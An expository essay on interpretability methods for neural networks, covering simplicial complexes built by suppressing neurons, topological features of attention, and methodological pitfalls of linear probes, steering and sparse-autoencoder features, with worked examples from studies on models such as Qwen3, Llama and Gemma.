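A hypergraph is a graph whose edges can join any number of nodes, and a directed hypergraph can record that $a$ and $b$ together affect the target. Finding all such relations takes a lot of computation. Bleher notes in *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) that the number of candidates grows like $3^N$ for $N$ neurons, because each neuron can belong to the source group, the target group or neither. Eight neurons give about 6,600 combinations, and 768 give a number with 367 digits.

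A simplicial complex is more restricted. It is built from simplices, which are points, edges, filled triangles, solid tetrahedra and their higher-dimensional counterparts. A complex that includes a simplex must also include all of its faces, which are the smaller simplices it contains. For example, a filled triangle can appear only if its three edges do.

*Two's company, three (or more) is a simplex* (Giusti, 2016) explains why neuroscientists use simplicial complexes. A graph of co-firing shows the same triangle whether three neurons fire together or only ever fire in pairs. A simplicial complex fills in the triangle only if all three fire together.

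The vertices of a directed simplex have an order. The directed triangle $(a, b, c)$ has the edges $(a, b)$, $(a, c)$ and $(b, c)$ as faces. A filtration gives every simplex a number at least as large as those of its faces. The simplices with numbers up to any given threshold therefore form a valid complex, and raising the threshold adds simplices gradually.

### Moving the input to silence a neuron

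Bleher builds directed complexes from small feedforward networks that classify points $(x, y)$ by quadrant. One network has hand-set weights and eight hidden neurons. In its first layer, $n_1 = \max(x, 0)$ and $n_4 = \max(y, 0)$ detect positive coordinates, while $n_2$ and $n_3$ detect negative $x$ and negative $y$. Each neuron in the second layer represents a quadrant. The neurons for the upper right and upper left are

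$$n_5 = \max(0,\ n_1 - 1.25n_2 - 1.25n_3 + n_4),$$
$$n_6 = \max(0,\ -1.25n_1 + n_2 - 1.25n_3 + n_4).$$

At the point $(2, 2)$, $n_1$ and $n_4$ are 2 and $n_5$ is 4. Setting $n_5$ to zero while leaving the other two at 2 would create a state that no input can produce. The method avoids such states by changing the input until the chosen neurons are zero and letting the network compute the rest as usual.

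The movement lowers the chosen neurons at equal rates where possible, and changes the input as little as it can. If $J$ contains the derivatives of the $m$ chosen neurons that are still active with respect to the input, the input moves in the direction

$$v = J^{+}u, \qquad u = -\frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}(1, \dots, 1),$$

where $J^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, which picks the shortest suitable step. Suppressing $n_1$ moves the point left from $(2, 2)$ to $(0, 2)$. Along the way $n_5$ falls from 4 to 2, and $n_6$ starts to rise once $x$ drops below 1.6. Suppressing $n_5$ moves the point diagonally to the origin, so $n_1$ and $n_4$ fall to zero as well.

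The procedure repeats this for 128 inputs from the same quadrant. A statistical test then checks whether the target's typical shift at full suppression exceeds a small margin, usually 1% of the target's standard deviation over those inputs. If it does, the procedure adds an edge from the suppressed neuron to the target. To find triangles, it takes each edge $(a, b)$ and looks for a third neuron $c$ such that the edges $(a, c)$ and $(b, c)$ are already in the complex. It then suppresses $a$ and $b$ together and tests whether $c$ shifts. It builds larger simplices the same way.

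Each simplex also gets a filtration value, the share of the suppressed neurons' activation that must be removed before the target's shift becomes significant and stays so. If one of its faces has a higher value, the simplex takes that value instead. For the upper right quadrant, the edge from $n_1$ to $n_6$ enters at 0.17 and the edge from $n_5$ to $n_6$ at 0.84. Suppressing $n_1$ and $n_5$ together affects $n_6$ from 0.094 onwards, but the triangle $(n_1, n_5, n_6)$ enters only at 0.84, when its last edge does.

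### Edges without connections and triangles without joint effects

The complex for the upper right quadrant has ten edges. Four follow a connection in the network, two join neurons in the same layer, and four run from a later layer to an earlier one. An edge means that moving the input to silence one neuron also changes another, which may happen because both depend on the same coordinate. The edge from $n_5$ to $n_1$, for example, exists because the input movement that silences $n_5$ also reduces $x$. Ablating $n_5$ itself would have no effect on $n_1$.

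Moving the input would also be harder in a language model, because its inputs are discrete tokens, so one sentence can't change continuously into another. A researcher could move the token embeddings instead, but the embeddings in between would not correspond to any text and might produce activations that no real text does.

The rule about faces excludes the max example. If $a$ and $b$ depend on different parts of the input, suppressing $a$ leaves both $b$ and the target at 1. The complex then has no edge from $a$ to the target or to $b$, so the procedure never tests $a$ and $b$ together. The procedure also misses a simpler joint dependency in the handcrafted network. The neuron $n_5$ combines $n_1$ and $n_4$ much like an AND gate, and both have an edge to it. But $n_1$ depends only on $x$ and $n_4$ only on $y$, so there is no edge between them and therefore no triangle.

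The triangles that appear in the handcrafted networks don't require joint effects. Suppressing $n_1$ and $n_5$ together moves the input along the same path as suppressing $n_1$ alone, so the triangle $(n_1, n_5, n_6)$ adds nothing to the edge from $n_1$ to $n_6$. In a second handcrafted network, every triangle comes from suppressing a neuron together with its exact copy. Bleher acknowledges that the test only detects whether a joint suppression has an effect, not whether the effect differs from those of the individual neurons. To detect a difference, the test would have to measure something like the interaction in the table above.

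Some evidence suggests that interactions in larger models follow a similar rule. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) masked different sets of words or image patches in the inputs of a sentiment classifier and an image-captioning model, and estimated which sets interacted most strongly. When one member was removed from a strongly interacting set, the remaining set was also among the strongest more than 80% of the time.

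This doesn't justify the rule in the complexes, however, because Butler and colleagues average a feature's effect over cases where the other features are present and cases where they are absent. In the max example, removing $a$ has an effect of 0 when $b$ is present and 1 when $b$ is absent, so its average effect is ½. By their measure, $a$ and $b$ each matter separately, but the complexes use only removals from the intact state, where removing either feature alone has no effect.

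### Trained and untrained networks

In the handcrafted networks, the edges that enter first follow the designed computation. In the eight-neuron network, these edges join the active quadrant's neuron to its two sign detectors, in both directions. Bleher also compared the edges with connections found by ACDC, EAP and two versions of EAP-IG. Only between a third and half of the edges follow a connection, so only those could appear in the circuits found by these methods. In 26 of 32 comparisons, the other method kept all the edges that could appear.

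Training produced much larger complexes. Handcrafted networks had at most 23 simplices, counting single neurons, and none above a triangle. Trained networks with the same architectures had up to 365, including simplices of five neurons. But networks with random weights, tested on the same inputs, gave complexes of comparable size:

| Hidden neurons | Trained, range over quadrants | Untrained, range over quadrants and seeds |
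|---|---|---|
| 8 | 24–220 | 8–419 |
| 7 | 32–365 | 7–327 |

In the larger architecture, five of the twelve untrained complexes had more simplices than the trained network's complex for the same quadrant. Across all 24 untrained complexes, three reached simplices of five neurons. The size and dimension of a complex therefore don't show that the network learned its structure. Similarly, in Heap and colleagues' experiments with random transformers, a high interpretability score for a sparse autoencoder didn't show that the structure was learned. For one quadrant, the three random seeds gave 8, 370 and 419 simplices, so a single untrained network would have been a poor control.

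A neuron's place in the complex didn't show whether it was polysemantic either. In the second handcrafted network, six neurons mix both coordinates, but the neuron that represents a single quadrant belonged to the largest number of maximal simplices (those that aren't part of a larger one).

Bleher tested the method only on networks with seven or eight hidden neurons, and not on a language model or any other transformer. The 768 residual-stream neurons in one layer of GPT-2 give

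$$768 \times 767 \times 766 \approx 451 \text{ million}$$

ordered triples, and about 345 billion ordered sets of four. The rule about faces would remove many of these candidates, but nobody knows how many in a language model. One could restrict the search to a circuit that another method has already found, or treat groups of neurons as single vertices. Either choice would require knowing beforehand which neurons belong together.

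### Joint effects of attention heads in a language model

Butler and colleagues sampled combinations of attention heads instead of testing every one. They switched off random sets of heads in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and recorded the model's accuracy on the high-school US history questions from MMLU. They then trained decision trees to predict the accuracy from which heads remained on, and extracted the strongest interactions from the trees. They did this separately for three early, three middle and three late layers.

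They tested the result by using it to choose which heads to remove while preserving as much accuracy as possible. The baselines were the best of 5,000 random sets and LASSO, a regression that gives each head a single weight and so treats a joint effect as the sum of separate ones. In all three groups of layers, models pruned with ProxySPEX had higher accuracy on held-out questions than those pruned with either baseline. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, accounted for more of the predicted variation in late layers than in early ones.

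This is better evidence that joint effects matter in a language model than any complex from a tiny network, because it compares the method with one that ignores interactions. But some of the interactions may come from using accuracy as the measure. Suppose the right answer's score is 1.5 higher than the next answer's, and two heads each add 1 to it. Removing only one head leaves the answer unchanged, but removing both changes it. The heads therefore interact in their effect on accuracy, even though their effects on the score add up.

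### Persistent homology of attention

Most topological studies of transformers use persistent homology, which tracks how the shape of a set of points changes with scale. These studies don't measure joint effects. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) describes the usual construction, which joins two points once the distance between them is below a threshold and fills in a triangle once all three of its sides are below that threshold. As the threshold rises, separate clusters merge, and loops appear and fill in. A list called a barcode records the thresholds at which each cluster or loop begins and ends.

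A filled triangle in this construction adds no information beyond the distances between its three corners. *TIPS* (2026), which applies the method to a language model's token activations, notes that pairwise geometry determines both the clusters and the loops. The barcode can still be a useful summary, but its value depends on whether it predicts anything better than simpler summaries do.

The early paper *Betti numbers of attention graphs is all you really need* (2022) built graphs from BERT's attention weights and trained a linear classifier on their topological features. This classifier beat a conventional BERT classifier on the hidden test set of CoLA, a collection of grammatically acceptable and unacceptable sentences.

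AlMarri (2026), in *Zero-Dimensional Attention Topology for Linguistic Acceptability*, added a comparison with simple attention statistics. The study used a BERT model fine-tuned on CoLA, with 144 attention heads. If $P_{ij}$ is the attention that token $i$ pays to token $j$, the distance between them is

$$D_{ij} = 1 - \frac{P_{ij} + P_{ji}}{2}.$$

For each head, the method records the distances at which clusters of tokens merge. If three tokens have pairwise distances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, the closest two merge at 0.2 and the third joins them at 0.5. The 0.6 is not recorded because all the tokens are already connected. Ten summaries of the recorded distances per head, such as their average and sum, give 1,440 features for a logistic regression.

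The baseline used only four numbers per head, including how spread out the attention was and how much it differed between the two directions. The table gives the Matthews correlation between predicted and true labels, which is 0 for a classifier that always gives the same answer and 1 for a perfect one:

| Classifier | Same sources as training | Other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Topological features | 0.585 | 0.438 |
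| Simple attention statistics | 0.639 | 0.508 |
| BERT itself | 0.599 | 0.545 |

The topological features did worst in both columns. On sentences from other sources, they scored clearly below BERT, with a 95% interval for the difference from −0.174 to −0.041. They also scored below the simple statistics, but that difference is less certain because its interval, from −0.140 to 0.001, just includes zero. AlMarri could recalculate BERT's scores from saved predictions, but had only the recorded totals for the other two classifiers.

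Sentence length is also a possible confound, because a classifier could recover it from the features. A sentence of $n$ tokens has $n - 1$ merges, so dividing the sum of the merge distances by their average and adding 1 gives $n$ exactly. Length is an unlikely explanation for the result on this dataset, where a classifier that used only length scored 0. It would need a separate check on arguments or proofs, where valid and invalid examples may differ in length.

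Averaging the two directions of attention also discards information. Suppose three tokens arranged in a circle attend equally to one another, and then each shifts the same amount of attention from the token before it to the token after it. The distances, and therefore all the topological features, stay the same, but the simple statistics change. This may explain part of the performance gap, although AlMarri didn't test that. The 2022 study used a different set of topological features and different test sentences, so its positive result may still hold for those features.

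## What probe accuracy does and does not establish

High accuracy on held-out texts shows that a probe can predict the labels from a model's activations on similar texts. It does not establish that the model represents the concept the labels name, because a probe can reach the same accuracy in several other ways. Barez and colleagues recommend probes for comparing layers, checking whether sensitive information is present and generating hypotheses, but not as evidence of what a model uses.

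### A probe that learns the task itself

A probe may learn a rule that the language model never learned. For example, the probe mentioned earlier identifies individual words and memorises their grammatical categories.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks to measure how much a probe can learn this way. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random category, which it kept in every sentence. The language model can't have learned these categories, so a probe can only predict them by recognising words and memorising the assignments. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

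$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

Suppose a large neural network used as a probe scores 97% on the real categories and 92% on the random ones, while a linear probe scores 95% and 70%. Selectivity, the difference between the two scores, is 5 points for the network and 25 for the linear probe. The linear probe's 95% is therefore better evidence about the activations than the network's 97%.

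A control task has to assign its random labels to something that recurs in the test data. If a researcher shuffles the labels separately for every sentence, no probe can beat chance on new sentences, however much it memorises. Selectivity then equals accuracy minus chance, so it gives no information beyond accuracy. Whole arguments rarely recur, so a control task for validity could assign random labels to topics. For example, all arguments about dogs might get the label 1 and those about trains the label 0, and the test would use new arguments on the same topics.

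High selectivity does not establish that activations encode a property, because selectivity only measures the probe's capacity to memorise. If the valid arguments in a dataset are shorter than the invalid ones, a probe that detects length will score well on validity and badly on random labels, so its selectivity will be high even though it does not detect validity. Barez and colleagues therefore make too strong a claim when they write that high selectivity indicates that the activations genuinely encode the property.

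Voita and Titov (2020) proposed another approach, which measures description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels with the probe's help. For example, a sender and a receiver might both have the activations of 1,000 texts, while only the sender has the texts' yes-or-no labels. The sender transmits the first 100 labels at one bit each, and both train the same probe on them. If the probe then gives a later label the probability $p$, transmitting that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. A probe that gives every remaining label a probability of 0.9 needs 137 bits for the other 900, or 237 in total. If a probe needs 500 labels, also sent at one bit each, to reach the same confidence, the total is 576 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the shorter description shows that the property was easier to learn from the activations.

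Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. The argument for linear probes, as Millière describes it, is that they are more likely to rely on features that are explicit in the activations. Pimentel and colleagues (2020) argued that a complex probe can better estimate all the information in the activations. But a very flexible probe carries a risk. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues in which a sufficiently complex mapping could match even a randomly initialised network to a chosen causal model.

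### Information that was already in the text

The total amount of information isn't a useful measure of what a model has worked out, because the text contains at least as much. If $X$ is the text up to some token, $h$ the activations that the model computes from it, and $Y$ the label, then

$$I(Y; h) \leq I(Y; X),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. The reason is simple. Anyone who has the text can run the model to get the activations, so any prediction that is possible from the activations is also possible from the text.

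A layer can still make information easier to extract. Let $a$ be 1 if the first clause of a sentence contains "not" and 0 otherwise, let $b$ do the same for the second clause, and let the label be 1 if exactly one clause contains "not" and 0 otherwise. A linear probe on $a$ and $b$ can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly. Suppose an MLP block adds a neuron $n = \max(0,\ a + b - 1)$, which is 1 only when both clauses contain "not". The label equals $a + b - 2n$, so a linear probe can now classify all four correctly. The neuron adds no information about the label, since $a$ and $b$ already determine it.

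The information at a single token can increase from one layer to the next because attention brings it in from earlier tokens. The last token of a prompt might be a colon, which by itself contains no information about the argument before it. A probe on that token would start at chance and improve over the layers even if the model only copied some earlier words to that position.

The words of an argument and their order determine whether it is valid, so in principle a good enough classifier could predict validity from the text alone. A small probe's accuracy on a model's activations should therefore be compared with the same probe's accuracy on simpler baselines, such as word counts, the token embeddings before the first layer, and the activations of a network with random weights. If a probe on word counts also reaches 90%, then 90% accuracy at layer 20 is no evidence that the model worked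 out validity.

### Small samples and leaking folds

With few examples, a probe can separate anything. Take 32 texts with 768 activations each, the width of GPT-2's residual stream. To separate them, it is enough to find weights $w$ for which

$$w \cdot h_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if text } i \text{ is valid} \\ -1 & \text{if it is invalid.} \end{cases}$$

Fitting a linear probe exactly to 32 labelled activation vectors, each with 768 dimensions, means solving 32 equations with 768 unknowns. If none of the vectors is a weighted sum of the others, the equations have a solution for every one of the roughly 4.3 billion possible labellings. The linear separability of 32 valid and invalid arguments in activation space is therefore no evidence about validity.

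Cross-validation solves this problem but leaves a large margin of error. A classifier that guesses on 32 texts gets at least 22 right, or 69%, about once in 40 attempts. If a researcher probes 12 layers and reports the best one, the chance that at least one layer reaches 69% would be 26% if the layers were independent. The true chance is lower because neighbouring layers resemble each other. A permutation test accounts for this by repeating the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, many times with shuffled labels and checking how often they produce a score as high as the real one.

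Cross-validation can also fail when related texts end up in different folds (the parts it splits the data into). Suppose a dataset contains five paraphrases of each of 100 arguments, and all paraphrases of an argument share one randomly chosen label. With five random folds, more than 99% of the test texts have a paraphrase in the training data. A probe could then score far above chance on meaningless labels by identifying which argument a text paraphrases. Keeping all paraphrases of an argument in the same fold brings the probe's expected score back to 50%.

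Matched pairs can cause the opposite error. Researchers often write a valid and an invalid argument on the same topic so that the topic doesn't predict the label. If the valid version is in the training data and the invalid one is in the test data, a probe that has memorised the topic will predict the wrong label, and its accuracy may fall below 50%. Both versions should therefore also be in the same fold. A stricter test also holds out whole sentence templates or logical forms, because a probe that has learned the wording "All A are B" may fail on "Every A is a B".

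### Information that the task doesn't need

A probe can pass all these controls and still decode information that does not help the model do its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. They used older model designs that turned each sentence into a single vector. For one version of the task, they kept only sentence pairs in the past tense, so tense could not help a model choose between the three answers. They made similar versions with only singular subjects and only singular objects.

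They then probed the sentence vectors for the property they had held constant. For comparison, they trained the same models on an equal number of examples from the full dataset, where the property varied. The table gives the probes' accuracy for one of the models, a recurrent network that averages its states over the sentence. Guessing would give 50%.

| Property | Varied during training | Constant during training |
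|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Probe accuracy was almost the same whether or not the task could have required the property. Memorised words can't explain the scores, because the training and test data shared none of the words associated with each label. Much of the information came from the word embeddings, which an earlier model had learned from other text. In a separate comparison, replacing these pretrained embeddings with random ones before training on the full dataset lowered accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4% on tense and from 76.5% to 67.7% on the number of the subject.

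The control was imperfect because the rules for identifying tense and number matched the probing benchmark's labels only 88–89% of the time, so some sentences with the other value probably remained. But if the models encoded tense only when their task required it, removing most of its variation should have lowered the score by more than 0.1 points.

Tense, topic and even validity can all help a language model predict the next word in some text, so it is harder to say which information the model doesn't need. A model might encode validity because it helps to continue an essay, but not use it when a user asks whether an argument is valid.

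Two studies of models that write out their reasoning tested whether steering along a probe's direction changes what the model does. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026), a linear probe could decode how difficult a problem was, but steering along its direction had no more effect than steering along a random or perpendicular one. The model's average output stayed between 38,000 and 41,000 tokens at every steering strength. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) used an arithmetic task in which models search for a solution and can backtrack. Probes could decode whether the reasoning was correct, but steering along their directions gave no consistent improvement. A failed steering experiment doesn't prove that a model ignores the property, because the model can hold the same information in several places.

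### What a failed probe shows

Low probe accuracy is weaker evidence that a concept is absent than high accuracy is that it is present. In the example with two clauses, a linear probe on $a$ and $b$ fails although they completely determine the label. If all four combinations are equally common, the difference in means is zero. The early Othello probes failed for a similar reason, because researchers had labelled the pieces by colour instead of by player. The theorem by Garg and colleagues implies that a model can even store a concept linearly while interference from other concepts prevents a linear readout.

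A probe may also fail because it reads the wrong token or layer, or because it has too few examples to find a weak signal among thousands of activations. A larger probe might then succeed, but it would also be more likely to compute the label by itself. Barez and colleagues therefore consider it inappropriate to use probing to conclude that a property is absent. A negative result is stronger evidence if the same kind of probe can decode a similarly difficult property from the same tokens with the same number of examples. Even then, it only shows that the property isn't available in a form the probe can read.

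### When the label is the dataset

The controls so far deal with the probe and how researchers test it, but they don't help if another property of the texts varies with the label. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied an extreme case in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. They asked whether Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model with 40 layers, internally represents three kinds of reasoning differently: deduction, which draws conclusions that must follow; induction, which generalises from cases; and abduction, which looks for the best explanation.

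The experiment used 250 questions from each of three benchmarks. LogiQA 2.0, a set of logic questions about short passages, represented deduction. ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, represented induction. αNLI, which asks which of two hypotheses better explains a pair of observations, represented abduction. At layer 32, a linear probe on the last token of the prompt identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy in five-fold cross-validation. In 5,000 rounds with shuffled labels, no score came close enough to 100% to suggest that the result was luck.

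The label "deductive" applied to exactly those questions that came from LogiQA, so the probe could have detected anything that distinguishes the benchmarks. For example, αNLI offers two options and the others four, ARC questions are about science, and LogiQA questions come with a passage. When the researchers left out αNLI, so that all questions had four options, the probe still did almost perfectly. It had been near chance in the earliest layers because every prompt ended with the same words, so the last token had nothing to distinguish the questions until attention brought in information from earlier tokens. The improvement in later layers therefore doesn't suggest that the model gradually worked out the kind of reasoning.

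To remove the influence of format, Sahoo and colleagues used a regression to predict each activation from the question's benchmark, its number of options, and the length of the model's response. They subtracted the predictions and trained a new probe on what was left. Its accuracy was about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They conclude that format explains the entire separation and that no geometry specific to reasoning remains.

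This conclusion doesn't follow, because the result would have been the same whatever the activations contained. Consider a regression on the benchmark alone. Its best prediction for a LogiQA question is the average activation over all LogiQA questions, so subtracting the predictions leaves

$$r_i = h_i - \bar{h}_{\text{benchmark of } i}.$$

These residuals average zero within each benchmark, and therefore within each kind of reasoning. A linear probe depends on differences between those averages. To see this, start with all its weights at zero, so that it gives each of the three classes a probability of ⅓. The slope of the training loss with respect to the weights for class $k$ is proportional to

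$$\sum_i \left(\tfrac{1}{3} - [y_i = k]\right) r_i = \tfrac{1}{3}\sum_i r_i - \sum_{i:\, y_i = k} r_i = 0,$$

where $[y_i = k]$ is 1 if question $i$ belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise. Both sums on the right are zero. The loss of a logistic regression has no other valleys, so a slope of zero means that the probe can't improve by using the activations at all.

Adding the number of options and the response length to the regression doesn't change this. The small difference from 33.3% is unsurprising, because Sahoo and colleagues used a regularised regression, which doesn't fully remove each average, and because the averages in a training fold differ slightly from those in the full data.

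Suppose Qwen3-14B had a neuron that was 1 during deduction and 0 otherwise, on any text. In this dataset, the benchmark would predict the neuron's value exactly, so the neuron's residual would always be 0. The procedure would remove a perfect detector of deduction as completely as it removed the number of options. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that including the benchmark may remove genuine signal, and suggest using only the number of options and the response length. That version wouldn't show whether the probe detects reasoning either, because vocabulary and topic would still distinguish the benchmarks.

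The experiment shows that a perfect score can be worthless as evidence that a model represents reasoning. A probe trained to identify the benchmark also scored 100%, and with this dataset the two probes are the same probe. But the design can't separate format from reasoning, so the experiment also doesn't show that the model lacks representations of the three kinds of reasoning.

Two further tests offer little help. In one, the researchers wrote a short description of each kind of reasoning and assigned every written answer to the description with the most similar activations. The assignments matched the benchmark's label for 42.5% of answers, which the paper interprets as a sign that the model reasons in much the same way throughout. If the figure covers all 750 answers, it is about five standard errors above the 33.3% expected by chance, so the match is weak but unlikely to be luck. It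 is also hard to interpret, because the description of deduction mentions syllogisms and modus ponens, which a deductive answer need not mention, and an answer about science may resemble the description of induction because of its topic.

The other test steered the model on at most 15 questions it had got wrong, by adding the difference between the average activations of two kinds of reasoning. This corrected 40.0% of the answers, compared with an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions. On 15 questions, the gap is little more than one answer. Five random directions did at least as well, which gives a p-value of (5 + 1)/(20 + 1), or 0.286. With 20 random directions, the lowest possible p-value was 1/21, or 0.048, so the chosen direction had to beat all of them to reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

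### A crossed design

To separate the kind of reasoning from the format, every kind has to appear in every format. Suppose one activation is the sum of a format signal, which is 10 for exam questions and 0 for dialogues, and a reasoning signal, which is 1 for deduction and 0 for induction. If all deductive items are exam questions and all inductive ones are dialogues, the activation is 11 for deduction and 0 for induction. Subtracting the average for each format leaves 0 for both. In a crossed dataset, the same subtraction preserves the reasoning signal:

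| Format | Deduction | Induction | Format average | Deduction, residual | Induction, residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam question | 11 | 10 | 10.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Dialogue | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

The items themselves should also share their topics and words. An example by the philosopher Charles Peirce comes close, because it makes all three kinds of argument from the same three sentences:

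| Kind | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | All the beans from this bag are white. These beans are from this bag. | These beans are white. |
| Induction | These beans are from this bag. These beans are white. | All the beans from this bag are white. |
| Abduction | All the beans from this bag are white. These beans are white. | These beans are from this bag. |

A researcher could write such triples on hundreds of topics and present each one as an exam question, a dialogue and a short essay. They would train the probe on two of these formats and test it on the third, using different topics for training and testing. A probe that had only learned to recognise formats would have no basis for predictions on the new one.

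A probe couldn't distinguish Peirce's three arguments by word counts, but it could use the position of the sentences or learn that a conclusion beginning with "all" signals induction. The dataset would therefore need variants in which these cues fail. For example, "the next bean will be white" can be deduced from a statement about all the beans in the bag or inferred inductively from fifty white beans.

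If the probe passed this test, it would show that the activations distinguish the three kinds of problem across formats, but not that the model solves them in different ways. The model could classify a question as abductive and then apply the same method it uses for everything else.

### One direction for reasoning and memory

A similar confound affects the claim that models have a general direction for reasoning. In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared questions that call for reasoning, such as school mathematics problems, with questions that call for memory, such as facts about famous people. They computed the difference between the two groups' mean activations at the last token of the question. They did this for models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from four families, including Llama 3 8B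 and Gemma 2 9B. The resulting direction separated the two groups across several datasets, including some in languages other than English.

Hong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to score the questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, from 0 for pure memory to 1 for pure reasoning. The rank correlation between these scores and the questions' positions along the direction was 0.84 in Llama and 0.75 in Mistral 7B. All the questions come from the same benchmark, so its format can't explain the correlation. But the questions with high scores are probably more often about physics or mathematics and contain more numbers, and both GPT-4o and the models could have responded to those differences. The researchers checked that the pattern held across different academic subjects, but a comparison with word counts would have been a more direct test.

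The difference between the mean activations of two groups of texts is always a single vector. If the groups differ in topic, vocabulary, length and the need for calculation, that vector combines all four differences. Finding a single direction that separates the groups is therefore not evidence that the model has a single variable for reasoning.

Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, added several of the missing controls in a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B. In a first comparison between mathematics problems and factual questions, the length of the question alone separated the groups with an AUROC of 0.994. Nabi then put together 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions with similar lengths, and got these results:

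| Classifier | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the question | 64.8% | 0.665 |
| Weighted word counts | 96.0% | 0.991 |
| Activations, random labels | 48.8% | 0.482 |
| Activations, difference in means at the best layer | 99.8% | 1.000 |
| Activations, full linear probe at the best layer | 99.8% | 1.000 |

The random-label control rules out the possibility that the probe can fit any set of labels, but it doesn't rule out the confound. A classifier that only counts words does nearly as well as a probe trained on the activations. In the first layer, the difference-in-means probe had an AUROC of about 0.992, practically the same as the word-count classifier's.

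The probe on activations ends up beating the word-count classifier by only 15 questions out of 400. Nabi argues that the activations must therefore contain more than surface word statistics. That may be true, but better knowledge of vocabulary could explain the gap without any representation of reasoning. The word-count classifier had to learn the relevant vocabulary from a few hundred examples, while the language model was trained on far more text and may already represent "kilometres" and "dollars" as similar in the relevant way.

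The direction was also specific to one version of the model. Nabi compared it with the corresponding direction in a public version of Qwen3-0.6B that had gone through reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The cosine similarity between the two directions averaged only 0.45 across the layers, where 1 would mean they were the same. A new probe still separated the groups perfectly. Nabi didn't train the second model, so differences other than the reinforcement learning may have contributed. Even so, researchers can't assume that a direction stays valid when a model's weights change.

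Hong and colleagues also report steering results, which word counts can't explain. They pushed the models towards the reasoning side on reasoning questions and towards the memory side on memory questions, tuning the strength on separate validation data. Accuracy rose by 0.8 to 15.5 percentage points in 22 of 24 combinations of model and dataset and stayed the same in the other two. Llama, for example, went from 49.0% to 53.1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 24.2% to 33.5% on the reasoning part of MMLU-Pro.

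The researchers chose the sign and strength of the steering to improve accuracy, so other directions might also have produced some gain. The main results don't include random directions tuned in the same way. In one test, Hong and colleagues selected 184 questions that Llama had answered incorrectly, so its accuracy on them started at 0 and could not fall. Steering raised it to 21%. Sahoo and colleagues found that random directions corrected 31.7% of wrong answers, although they used a different model and fewer options per question.

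Varying the strength of the push gives better evidence. Pushing towards the reasoning side raised accuracy on GSM8K, while pushing the other way raised it on the memory part of MMLU-Pro. A push that only disturbed the model would be unlikely to have opposite effects like these. The direction therefore probably influences how the models answer, but it could do so by making them more likely to write out a calculation or to state a fact directly. Either habit would improve answers to the questions it suits, without the models switching between separate mechanisms for reasoning and memory.

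### Sparse features and cue words

Sparse autoencoders split activations into many features, so they could in principle separate reasoning from the words that accompany it. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* Earlier studies had looked for features that were more active on written reasoning than on other text, and called the best ones reasoning features. But written reasoning also contains more words such as "wait", "but" and "let".

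Ma and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect that SAEs will favour such words. Suppose an activation consists of a cue with strength 1 along one direction, plus a varied component of length 3 spread over 900 other directions, all perpendicular to one another. The varied component stands for everything that differs between one piece of reasoning and the next. Its strength along any single direction is typically 3/√900, or 0.1. If the SAE's penalty sets strengths below 0.3 to zero and subtracts 0.3 from the others, the cue keeps a strength of 0.7, but their theorem implies that on average at most 0.3% of the varied component's squared length survives. The theorem assumes a fixed dictionary of perpendicular features, so it only suggests what may happen in a trained SAE.

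The researchers compared written solutions to problems with ordinary web text across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, mostly with Google's Gemma models. For each combination, they selected the 100 features with the largest Cohen's $d$ between the two kinds of text. The average $d$ of these features ranged from 0.68 to 1.04 in the main experiments, so they separated the texts reasonably well.

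They then inserted a few of the words or short phrases on which a feature was most active into ordinary text. This significantly raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination. These percentages include effects as small as $d = 0.2$ and are based on the best result from several ways of inserting the words. Large effects ($d \geq 0.8$) occurred in 23% to 66% of the features in the main experiments. Many of the supposed reasoning features therefore respond strongly to a few cue words, but the 90% figure overstates how many.

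The features that didn't respond to inserted words went through a second test. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, guessed what each feature detected. It then had up to ten rounds to try to write three texts without reasoning that activated the feature and three paraphrases of real reasoning that didn't. A text without reasoning counted if it produced more than half of the feature's highest activation on the original reasoning samples, and a paraphrase counted if it produced less than 5% of it. The procedure classed none of the 248 features as genuine reasoning features and 236 of them as confounds with high confidence. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given".

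This is good evidence that the features don't track reasoning independently of its wording. The significance of the zero figure is less clear, because a capable language model with ten attempts might find exceptions to almost any feature. The living-room feature from the earlier SAE experiments, for example, would fail on a French translation of the phrase. Running the procedure on features with a well-established meaning would show how often it rejects good ones. The procedure also examines features one at a time, so Ma and colleagues do not rule out that a model spreads information about reasoning across many features.

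A small steering experiment amplified three of the features in Gemma 3 12B. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 37.9% to 13.6% with one feature and to 20.2% with another, although the abstract describes the changes as minimal. The experiment had no comparison with random directions of the same size, so these losses could mean that the features matter for answering the questions or that steering this strongly in any direction disrupts the model.

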